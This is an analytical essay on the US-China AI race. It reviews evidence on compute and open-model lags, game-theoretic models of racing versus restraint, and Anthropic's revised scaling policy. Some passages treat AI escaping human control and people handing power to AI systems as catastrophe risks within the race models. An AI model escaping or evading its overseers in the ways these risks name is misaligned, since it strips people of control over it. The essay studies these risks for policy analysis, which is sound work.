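Frontier AI has two leading states, the case in which Snidal's result is least reassuring. Späth reaches a similar view through a different argument. He argues that the United States and China are in a "first-past-the-post" contest, like an election in which the candidate with the most votes wins the seat and the runner-up gets nothing. He thinks the loss from coming second compounds over time.

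According to Späth, all other states are in a different contest. None of them can control every layer of the technology, from minerals and chips to data and skilled researchers, so they compete to get good terms from those who do. They also need much less than full control. Ukraine has no frontier AI company on the scale of the American or Chinese ones, yet more than 200 of its companies work on AI-powered drones, and in April 2026 its army captured an enemy position using only unmanned machines.

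The second half of this argument is convincing, but the first half depends on how much better off the first actor to reach a decisive capability would be than the runner-up.

### Reasons to expect a large advantage

Compute is the most visible one. The United States has several times as much of it as China, and the gap between individual sites can be even wider. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres. They estimate that it has roughly 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the world's largest, and expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028.

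China is closer to the United States in data-centre electrical capacity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts 56 gigawatts in the United States by the end of 2026 and more than 24 in China, a ratio of a little over two to one. These figures include data centres of every kind, and published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15, so they are only rough evidence about AI. Still, they suggest that China lacks good chips more than it lacks buildings or power. Cottier and Bye blame export controls for Huawei's lag behind Nvidia in chip performance and efficiency. That lag may not be permanent. Späth reports that former ASML engineers in Shenzhen have copied the company's most advanced type of chipmaking machine, although in June 2026 it was unclear whether the copy fully worked.

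The other main reason is that AI can speed up AI research. Suppose a company's model helps its researchers build a better model sooner, and the better model helps them more. If each step shortens the next by enough, progress accelerates in what researchers call an intelligence explosion, and a lead of a few months could become enormous. More compute strengthens the effect, because a company with five times as many chips can run about five times as many copies of the same AI researcher. Companies have at least begun to work this way. Stewart, for example, mentions OpenAI's "soaring" internal spending on AI coding. But this spending does not show that each gain is large enough to keep progress accelerating.

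AI also already makes armed forces more effective, which is what matters on Powell's account. In tests that Späth cites, 20 people using the Pentagon's Maven system chose targets as quickly and efficiently as a team of 2,000 had during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In early 2026 the system helped American planners select more than 1,000 targets in Iran within a day. This shows what AI can do against an opponent that has much less of it, but it is little evidence of what AI can do against an opponent whose AI is a few months behind.

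### Reasons to expect a small one

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best proprietary ones. Since anyone can download open-weight models, their lag is a rough measure of how long the leading developers keep a capability to themselves. Raschka found that several flagship open-weight models were two to six months behind when they came out. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, 2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on December 3, almost twice Kimi's lag on that date.

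Other measures give similar or somewhat longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average lag of about four months based on Epoch AI's index, and 4.4 months based on its own analysis of data on the length of tasks AI can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figures are consistent with Raschka's. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag for hacking and other cyber skills.

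All these figures probably understate the leaders' advantage, since the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The trend is also hard to measure. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging models from different years by one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period when it was designed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that AI leads don't last, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. That figure is now old. Kimi K3.1 Pro's distance from the leading model on Artificial Analysis's index is a different measure, but it doesn't suggest that the gap has kept closing.

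Followers catch up partly through distillation, in which developers train a cheaper "student" model on the answers of a more advanced one. American companies accuse Chinese ones of doing this without permission, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share information to stop it. Späth doubts that they can reliably prevent it, but he also cautions that followers may not always catch up as quickly as they have in recent years.

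Capabilities also become cheap quickly once they exist. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for 0.04 cents a question. The cost falls about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years.

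The exact rate is uncertain. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), the full report behind that summary, dates the 13-fold trend from 2023, and only coarser evidence extends it back to 2021. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and level of performance. These figures are for the price of using a model, while building the next frontier model remains extremely expensive. Cheap use therefore helps Ukraine more than it helps China catch up with the United States.

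### Why a lag in months can mislead

The faster AI improves, the more a lag of four months matters. In Mozilla's analysis, the length of task that the best closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that pace, a lag of 4.4 months means that the leader can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the follower can. If AI-assisted research cut the doubling time to one month, the same lag would mean tasks about 21 times as long.

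Whether a country needs to reach an AI capability before its rival, or only needs to reach it, also depends on what the AI is for. A country that gets a new cancer drug four months after its rival has lost very little, but it could lose a great deal if the rival finds a flaw in its power grid four months before its own engineers do. The cyber lag of six to seven months is therefore more worrying than its length suggests.

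Späth's first-past-the-post claim looks doubtful at the present pace of AI progress. He himself says that open models catch up within three to six months and that frontier models are close in ability. A runner-up that close behind loses some sales and perhaps some security, but not the whole contest. His claim would be much stronger if AI began to sharply accelerate AI research, because the leader's compute would then give it a bigger advantage and each month of lag would leave rivals further behind.

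### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept for the sake of argument that AGI may come soon, but still conclude that racing to build it is in no country's interest. The view they oppose rests on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, a nation's safety depends on who gains that advantage, and some rival is racing or soon will be.

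They set out the choice as payoffs for one state facing one rival. In the table below, the middle column adds the dangers of a race, and the last column adds their doubts about the decisive advantage.

| What happens | As supporters of racing see it | With the dangers added | With doubts about the prize added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| This state races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
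| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the ranking of the numbers matters. In the first column, a state does better by racing no matter what its rival does, so the situation is a prisoner's dilemma.

A mutual race raises several separate risks, which lower its payoff. AI might escape human control, its owners might misuse it, a frightened rival might start a preventive war, rapid disruptions might pile up until society could not cope, and people might gradually hand over power to AI systems. Technical work on making AI do what its designers intend directly addresses only the first risk. The others require laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to build.

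Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead in AI would be enough for hegemony. If AI capability is measured in levels, they think a country might need to be at level 30 to dominate a rival at level 15, whereas supporters of racing seem to assume that at some level a lead of one is enough. Military strength also depends on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, which AI can't produce overnight. And a rival could stop the gap from growing by sabotaging or bombing the leader's data centres, or by stealing its model. AI companies' security is generally thought to reach only level two or three on a five-level scale, and it takes level five to keep out the best-resourced states.

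The obvious objection is that an intelligence explosion might move one country many steps ahead before anyone could react. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such fast progress would also make the country more likely to lose control of its AI, and a country that has lost control has no decisive advantage. This is a good reason not to want an intelligence explosion, but it is less reassuring to a government that expects its rival to start one, because that government could suffer whether or not the rival kept control.

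The payoffs in the last column are also not enough to favour restraint. Racing alone now yields 3, the same as mutual restraint, but if the rival races, racing yields 1 and restraint yields 0. A state that took its rival's behaviour as given would therefore never do worse by racing. To support restraint, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that cooperation would bring benefits of its own and that a state that races makes its rival more likely to race.

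### When the belief is enough

Psychologists have found that people can easily mistake a contest for a zero-sum one. In Daniel Meegan's *Zero-sum bias* (2010), students who saw that many classmates had received high grades expected the next grade to be lower, even though the teacher could give any number of high grades. *Win-win denial* (2022), by Samuel Johnson and colleagues, found that people often deny that both sides gain from an ordinary purchase. These experiments did not involve governments, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites Daniel Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon's work on "hawkish biases", which documents a systematic leaning towards competitive strategies.

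The last column of the table shows how a belief can start a race that the payoffs alone don't require. Suppose A's leaders are sure that if they race, B will follow. Racing then gives A a payoff of 1. If A holds back, it gets 3 when B does the same and 0 when B races anyway. If A's leaders put the chance of B racing anyway at 50%, restraint is worth 1.5 on average, so they hold back. If they put it at 80%, restraint is worth only 0.6, so they race, even though neither B nor the payoffs have changed. Racing becomes the better choice when they put the chance above two-thirds, though the exact threshold depends on the payoffs, which are only illustrative.

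Leaders who think that only one country can win tend to assume that the other side thinks so too and will race. Once they start racing themselves, the other side has evidence for the same assumption about them. The Cairo Review's essay calls the US-China arms race a self-fulfilling prophecy, and argues that either capital's perception that the other is ahead may matter more than the real balance. It warns that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI with chips made in Taiwan, it might act against the island when it otherwise would not have.

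Belief is probably not the whole explanation, because companies in both countries would build better AI for profit even if neither government feared the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that a true race to AGI had not begun, citing low government investment in frontier systems, the free movement of researchers between countries and laboratories, and the many frontier models with open weights. Researchers' movement has since become less free, as China is reportedly restricting foreign travel by people in advanced AI work, according to Späth. The evidence from open weights still largely holds. Moonshot released the weights of its best model in November 2026, and Mozilla notes that Washington debated banning open models and decided against it. If governments were convinced that a lead of a few months would decide who dominates the world, they would probably not let companies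 give such models away.

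## Why rivals race when both would prefer to slow down

The third premise of the argument is that each leader has reason to race even if all of them would prefer joint restraint. People usually raise it as a warning about China. In 2025 the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected that halting superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues report in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026).

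That is a fair objection to stopping alone. The premise is stronger: two rivals who would both rather slow down will fail to do so together. Whether they fail depends on how each ranks four outcomes: both hold back, both race, it races alone, or it holds back alone.

### Two games with the same four outcomes

In both tables, the first number in each cell is the state's own payoff and the second is its rival's.

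| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| State races | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

| Trust game | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| State races | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state whose rival holds back gets 7 by racing and 6 by holding back. If the rival races, the state gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. Racing is better for the state either way, and the same is true for its rival, so both race and get 5 each when they could have had 6. This is the only stable outcome, or Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

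The trust game has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual racing. A state does best to restrain if its rival restrains, because 6 is more than 5, and to race if its rival races, because 3 is more than 1. Its choice therefore depends on what it expects the rival to do. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice only if the state thinks the chance that its rival will restrain is more than two-thirds. At 60%, it expects 4.0 from restraint and 4.2 from racing, so it races, even though both sides would prefer mutual restraint.

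An institution has a harder job in the prisoner's dilemma because it has to change the payoffs, for example by fining any state that races. A fine of more than 1 turns the first table into a trust game, and a fine of more than 2 makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch only half of all breaches, the fines have to be twice as large. Information alone doesn't help, because a state that learns its rival will restrain can still get 7 by racing.

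In the trust game, information can be enough to end the race. If inspectors raise each side's confidence in the other's restraint from 60% to 70%, both sides will slow down without anyone being punished.

A promise to hold back is weak evidence in both games, though for different reasons. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state gains by breaking its promise, so its rival will believe it only if it gives up the ability to break it, perhaps by putting some of its chips under joint control. In the trust game, a state that expects restraint has no reason to cheat. But a state that intends to race would make the same promise, because it too does better if its rival holds back (a payoff of 5 instead of 3). In both games, a state therefore needs some way to check its rival's promise.

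Rivals who meet repeatedly have one more option, which is to threaten each other with a future race. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, gives an exact condition for the simplest such arrangement, in which both sides restrain until someone detects a breach and then race for ever. It holds if

(1 − δ) × *G* ≤ δ × ψ × *v*

Here *G* is what a state gains in one period by cheating, *v* is how much better off it is each period under joint restraint than in a joint race, and ψ is the chance that a breach is detected. The weight the state gives to the next period relative to this one is δ, which ranges from 0 to 1. In the first table, *G* and *v* are both 1. If every breach is detected, the threat deters any state with a δ of at least 0.5. If only one in ten is detected, δ must be at least 0.91, so only very patient states will hold back.

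The threat of punishment in later rounds does not deter a state that expects to win the whole AI contest by breaching an agreement, because it expects no later rounds.

### How states that want only safety end up racing

Rivals who want only safety can end up in either game through the security dilemma, a term John Herz coined in 1950. Robert Jervis worked out its logic in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). As Dasdan notes, Jervis treated it sometimes as a prisoner's dilemma and sometimes as a trust game, which Jervis called by its older name, stag hunt.

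Jervis thought the danger depended on whether attack is easier than defence, and whether a state's rivals can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Fortresses protect a country without alarming its neighbours much, but the neighbours can't count on fast tanks being meant only for defence. The danger is greatest when attack is easier and rivals can't tell the two kinds of preparation apart, because even a peaceful state then has to prepare as if its rival were hostile.

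AI seems to worsen the security dilemma because its offensive and defensive uses are hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair them or break into someone else's systems, and a rival that knows only that the model exists cannot tell which the owner intends. It is less clear whether AI favors attack or defense, and the answer may differ between hacking, drones and intelligence work. Jervis's analysis also leaves out the commercial motive, which no promise from a rival government would remove.

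### The first race model and its awkward finding

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the first formal model of an AI race. In the model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each has a given level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 minus the team's safety level.

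A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster. Everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, a losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a level just below *s* − 0.3. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster, so the follower's expected payoff from overtaking is roughly *s* − 0.3. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s* × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the level of enmity between the teams. At full enmity (*e* = 1) this is 0, so the follower will overtake any leader whose safety level is above 0.3. The leader therefore chooses 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. With the same lead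 but enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose 0.6, and the chance falls to 40%. With full enmity and a lead of only 0.1, the chance rises to 90%.

The model treats a team that takes no precautions as certain to cause a disaster, so these percentages are not forecasts. But they show why races are more dangerous when they are close and the teams are enemies, and why adding teams increases the danger. If skill varies at random between 0 and 1, the best team leads the second-best by an average of 1/3 when there are two teams and 1/6 when there are five. At full enmity, this smaller lead raises the average chance of disaster from 67% to 83%.

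*Racing to the precipice* finds that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, which its abstract calls surprising. A team that knows it is nearly level with its rivals can tell whether dropping one more precaution would decide the race, which it couldn't judge without knowing how close they were.

However, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) find in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that news about a rival's capabilities raises the danger if it reveals a close race and lowers it if it reveals a wide gap. They find that openness is harmful overall only when a small lead makes victory very likely. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) examines the related worry that a developer that warns the public about what its model can do also shows its competitors that those capabilities are achievable.

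This makes inspections harder to design. In a trust game, a state needs to know whether its rival is holding back. But if inspectors also reveal how far the rival has got, they may both reassure the state and provoke it to race.

### Which game is the AI race?

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) offer a simple rule for telling the two games apart. In their report for the American research organisation RAND, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, two identical countries each choose between steady development and faster development that neglects safety. One of them will reach AGI first. If only one country races, the careful one has a chance *x*, below 50%, of getting there first. If either races, both suffer a shared loss *c*, which represents accidents, misuse and war.

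Say that first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2 and *x* is 25%. These values produce the prisoner's dilemma shown earlier when *c* is 1, and the trust game when *c* is 3. The switch comes at 2, because racing alone adds 25 percentage points to a country's chance of a prize worth 8 more. In general, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − *x*) × (value of first place − value of second place) > *c*

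The rule links the third premise to the second. If second place were worth 6, the switch would lower the payoff by 1. So if governments shared the doubts about AI hegemony, cooperation would be easier even if nobody changed their mind about the dangers.

However large *c* becomes, though, a country in this model never does better by holding back while its rival races. This is because Abraham and colleagues assume that *c* is the same whether one country races or both do, so joining a race adds no danger. They list this assumption among the model's limitations.

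They also let the contest run over many rounds, with a chance *p* in each that nobody has reached AGI yet, so the countries now care about what their work earns in the meantime. In the prisoner's dilemma with a *c* of 1 and a *p* of 90%, joint restraint is stable as long as a careful country earns at least 0.11 more per round than it would by racing alone. If *p* is 50%, it has to earn at least 1 more. Restraint is thus easier to sustain while AGI still looks distant. But the result helps only if careful development is more profitable in the short run, which seems doubtful for a company that could sell a better model sooner by skipping tests. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, finds that risks which accumulate over time could also create conditions for cooperation.

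Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, conclude that the race to superintelligence is a trust game. They start from two assumptions usually used to justify racing, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that rational states put survival first. If both are true, they argue, a race raises the risks of great-power war, of losing control of the technology and of undermining liberal democracy, so states that want to survive should prefer mutual restraint.

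*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, puts a number on this. Suppose that if both sides pause, nobody builds superintelligence and each gets 0. A side that builds it alone either wins or causes a disaster that ruins everyone. Building alone is then worse than a joint pause once the probability of disaster exceeds

value of winning ÷ (value of winning + harm of disaster)

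The threshold is 10% if disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. It doesn't depend on how bad losing would be, because a side whose rival has paused is not about to lose. The post concludes from this that fear of losing can't turn a trust game into a prisoner's dilemma. That is correct, but fear of losing still matters, because the worse a defeat would be, the more certain a state has to be that its rival will pause before it pauses itself.

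Dasdan is less hopeful. *The Tragedy of Productivity* argues that AI developers are in the same position as firms that keep working hours long, even though firms and workers would all gain from shorter hours under certain conditions. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted that technical progress would cut the working week to 15 hours within a century. Dasdan argues that this hasn't happened because each firm uses higher productivity to expand its output, for fear of losing customers to firms that do.

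Dasdan proves that a joint race is the only stable outcome of a single round if each rival does better by racing, whatever the others do, and all would prefer joint restraint to a joint race. The proof is sound, but it assumes the conditions of a prisoner's dilemma, so it does not help to decide whether AI is one. Dasdan offers informal arguments on that question and concedes that AI may be an assurance problem instead. The paper's "Tragedy Index" puts AI governance at 3,981, against 1,000 each for climate change, bank runs and nuclear rivalry. Dasdan assigned the grades behind these scores, so the index is best read as one person's judgement. Each step up in a grade multiplies its value by ten, and lowering two of AI's five grades by one step each, as in the paper's milder scenario, cuts its score to 1,585.

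### Putting a price on losing control

Roussel and colleagues drop RAND's assumption that a second racer adds no danger. They also allow one country to be ahead of the other. Two states each choose to pause or to race towards superintelligence, and the model uses these symbols:

- *s* is the safety level, the chance that the winner keeps control of its AI. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races, so racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins.
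- *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*.
- *C* is the cost of lost control, measured against a safe win. Both states get −*C* if it happens.
- Δ is the capability gap between the leader and the follower.
- σ is technological uncertainty. The larger it is, the less a lead or a burst of speed decides the result.
- *P* is a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice. For the leader it is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), and the follower has the rest. At parity Δ is 0 and each has 50%.
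- *B* is the boost from racing, equal to (1 − *s*) ÷ σ. Racing against a state that pauses multiplies the racer's odds of winning by e^*B*.

A state whose rival pauses does best to pause too once *C* reaches

*W* ÷ (1 − *s*) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1

A state whose rival races does best to pause anyway once *C* reaches

*sW* ÷ (1 − *s*) × (e^*B* − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1

For two equal states with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, *B* is 1.5, and racing alone raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. The first formula gives 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.6. The second gives 5.67 × 3.48 × 0.5 − 1, or about 8.9. The payoffs to one state show what happens on either side of these thresholds.

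| What happens | *C* = 1 | *C* = 4 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| This state races alone | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |
| Only the rival races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |

When *C* is below 1.6, the state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, the state does better by matching its rival, so the game is a trust game. Above 8.9, the state does better by pausing even if its rival races, because a second racer would make catastrophe even more likely.

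Both thresholds fall if winning matters less or if speed does less to decide the winner.

| Two equal states | Pause if the rival pauses, once *C* reaches | Pause whatever the rival does, once *C* reaches |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Doubling σ affects the second threshold so much because it halves *B*, from 1.5 to 0.75. A state that races alone then has only a 68% chance of winning, and a state that pauses alone has a 32% chance instead of 18%. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their formulas somebody always wins, so σ measures how much luck affects the contest.

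When *W* is 1, losing safely is worth 0, so a *C* of 1.6 means that a government considers the drop from defeat to catastrophe 1.6 times as large as the drop from victory to defeat. Anyone who thinks that lost control could mean human extinction would probably set *C* well above 1.6, and perhaps above 8.9. An official who regards Chinese dominance as not much better than extinction would set it below 1.6. Two people who agree on the odds of disaster can therefore disagree about which game they are in.

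The thresholds also depend on the 15% risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. Putting 5% into the same formulas gives thresholds of about 2.9 and 5.2. The second threshold falls, even though racing is less dangerous, because the model uses a single number for both the danger of racing and the speed gained by it, so lowering the danger also lowers the speed. Real developers may be able to gain a lot of speed with little added danger, or the reverse.

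If both states pause in this model, one of them still builds superintelligence, but safely, which is why a joint pause is worth 0.5 to each. A real moratorium might mean that nobody builds it for decades. If a government considered that delay no better than losing, and the other payoffs stayed the same, its first threshold would rise from 1.6 to about 5.7. If it valued the delay as highly as winning, it would never race against a rival that had paused.

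Suppose one state is far enough ahead (Δ = 0.2, with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1) to have an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice. Once *C* passes about 1.4, the leader prefers to pause whatever its rival does. The follower keeps racing until *C* reaches about 3.6, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Above 3.6 both pause, and neither needs to trust the other. Two equal states reach that point only at 8.9, so on these figures stopping is hardest when rivals are nearly equal.

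### When rivals can watch and respond

A state in that model chooses once and cannot react. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competitors who can change speed at any moment and see each other do so. Fudenberg and Koh wrote the paper after Dario Amodei's call for pacing in September 2026. Their competitors are profit-seeking firms, but they think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

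Each firm chooses how fast to advance its capabilities, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. While it is above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The chance of disaster per year, called the hazard, may grow as capabilities get further ahead of safety.

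A firm that races increases its own profits at a rate α and reduces its rival's at a smaller rate β. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow by α − β a year. If both pace, meaning they keep exactly to the safety threshold, each firm's profits grow by *g*(α − β).

Suppose *g* is 0.4, α is 20% and β is 10%. Joint racing brings growth of 10% a year and joint pacing 4%. Pacing costs the firms 6 percentage points of growth, so it pays them to pace if that removes a risk of more than 6% a year. To see this exactly, let *r* be the rate at which firms discount future profits and λ the effective hazard, the constant yearly risk that would reduce the value of racing as much as the real, changing one does. For each unit of current profit, the two paths are worth:

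- joint racing: 1 ÷ (*r* + λ − (α − β))
- joint pacing: 1 ÷ (*r* − *g*(α − β))

The second is larger when λ exceeds (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is 0.6 × 10%, or 6%.

This figure comes from comparing payoffs, but Fudenberg and Koh prove that it is also the point at which pacing becomes stable. Racing remains stable past that point, until the hazard reaches (1 − *g*)α, or 12%, because a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up 0.6 × 20% of its own growth.

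| Effective hazard in the example | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below 6% a year | Only racing |
| 6% to 12% | Racing and pacing |
| Above 12% | Only pacing |

So firms that can watch each other perfectly never face a prisoner's dilemma in this model. Whenever both would prefer pacing, they can sustain it, because if one sped up, the other would immediately do the same. Between 6% and 12% they are in a trust game. Below 6% they race because both prefer to, but this can still be bad for everyone else, since the firms count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster.

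This changes when Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm's internal models stay hidden for a fixed time before release, because a firm can then race unseen and build a lead that its rival can't take back. With the figures above, a discount rate of 15% and a hazard that is constant above the threshold, pacing survives any delay if the hazard is above 12%. At 9% it survives delays of up to about 5.6 years, at 7% up to 19 months, and at 6.5% up to nine months. With longer delays, both firms would still be better off pacing, but each would gain by cheating, which brings back the prisoner's dilemma. Whether pacing lasts therefore depends largely on how long cheating could go undetected in practice.

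Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals raises the danger, but the teams in their model choose a safety level only once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to lower it. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can use the same information to detect cheating and respond. Openness therefore seems likely to help rivals who have already agreed to hold back and can still respond to a breach. It is riskier for rivals who have no agreement and are near the end of the race.

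If stopping is permanent, poor information causes a different problem. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, firms facing a high risk of disaster want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When they can't observe each other well, they enter a war of attrition, each carrying on in the hope that the other will stop first.

In the model, faster safety research also reduces what firms give up by pacing. In the example with a constant hazard, raising *g* from 0.4 to 0.7 lowers the two cutoffs from 6% and 12% to 3% and 6%, and a government could pay for that research without anyone else's agreement. If the firms start unequal, pacing requires the leader to wait while the follower races to catch up. American officials and companies that support pacing usually also want to keep their lead, but in this model they can't do both for long.

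Together, the models support a weaker version of the third premise than the one usually stated. Leaders who think the danger is small compared with the prize are in a prisoner's dilemma, and only penalties or rewards will stop them from racing. If they think the danger is large, they can keep to joint restraint without a world authority to punish them, but they need good evidence that the other side is doing the same. Existing institutions supply very little of this evidence and few penalties or rewards.

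### What the models leave out

Nearly all of these models treat a country as one person with one set of preferences. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president also competes against the other party in elections every four years, and may want a success now more than safety later. Domestic politics can also favor slowing down. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. A government that answers to those voters might find restraint more attractive than its strategic position suggests.

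The models also assume that players make calm, calculated decisions. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put people into a simplified race, and its title gives the main result. That result fits the reckless follower in Roussel and colleagues' model, although volunteers have much less to lose than governments do. The experiment doesn't show whether real firms behave this way.

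Some omissions in these papers may make the race look worse than it is. Abraham and colleagues mention that the second country to reach AGI might benefit from the first one's work, and that a hasty developer could cause a minor accident, provoke a public backlash and lose time. Roussel and colleagues would like to add a middle option, in which a state keeps developing but spends more on safety. They also end the contest when one state reaches superintelligence, which may make the race look safer than it is, because the loser might go on to build its own less carefully.

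Mistaken beliefs about risk are probably the most serious omission, because leaders act on the harm they expect. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, and cite open letters, polls and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The trend looks stronger among company leaders. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support for Amodei's call to pace development.

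One mistaken leader may be enough to start a race. Dasdan gives an example in which the first state would be happy to hold back if the second did, but the second prefers to race whatever the first does.

| Unequal rivals | Second restrains | Second races |
|---|---|---|
| First restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first state knows that the second will race, so it races too, and each ends up with 1 instead of 3. The public record suggests that Washington believes in AI hegemony more firmly than Beijing does. If so, a similar dynamic could draw China into a race it would not have chosen.

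The problem grows with the number of developers. Suppose racing is too dangerous to be worth it, and each developer independently has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding otherwise. With two developers, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 19%. With five it is 41%, even though each developer's chance of error is still 10%.

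## Whether competition has lowered safety and whether missing global rules are the cause

Competition has weakened AI companies' safety promises. It is harder to show that competition has made their systems less safe, and the lack of global rules explains only part of the pressure on these companies. Evidence for the fourth premise, that racing lowers safety and increases dangers everyone shares, has to come from what companies and governments have done when rivals were close behind them.

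### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out the safeguards a model would need at each level of danger. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. This commitment did not depend on what other companies did.

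The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026 and dropped that promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer commits to meeting the industry standard if other developers don't. Anthropic cites a "collective action problem", in which a careful developer that paused while others carried on would lose its ability to do safety research and leave the least careful to set the pace. Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

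Some of its remaining commitments depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead with a highly capable model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every close competitor has strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
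| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

The policy has no entry for the situation in the last row, which is the one that worries people most. In trust game terms, Anthropic will hold back if it has good evidence that its rivals are holding back. Anthropic also warns that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in, so these commitments may seldom take effect.

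The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that Anthropic was no longer committed to withholding a potentially unsafe model if someone else had released one first. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and the July version of the policy says that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" even in situations its table doesn't cover. Neither statement restores the old promise, because both leave Anthropic free not to pause.

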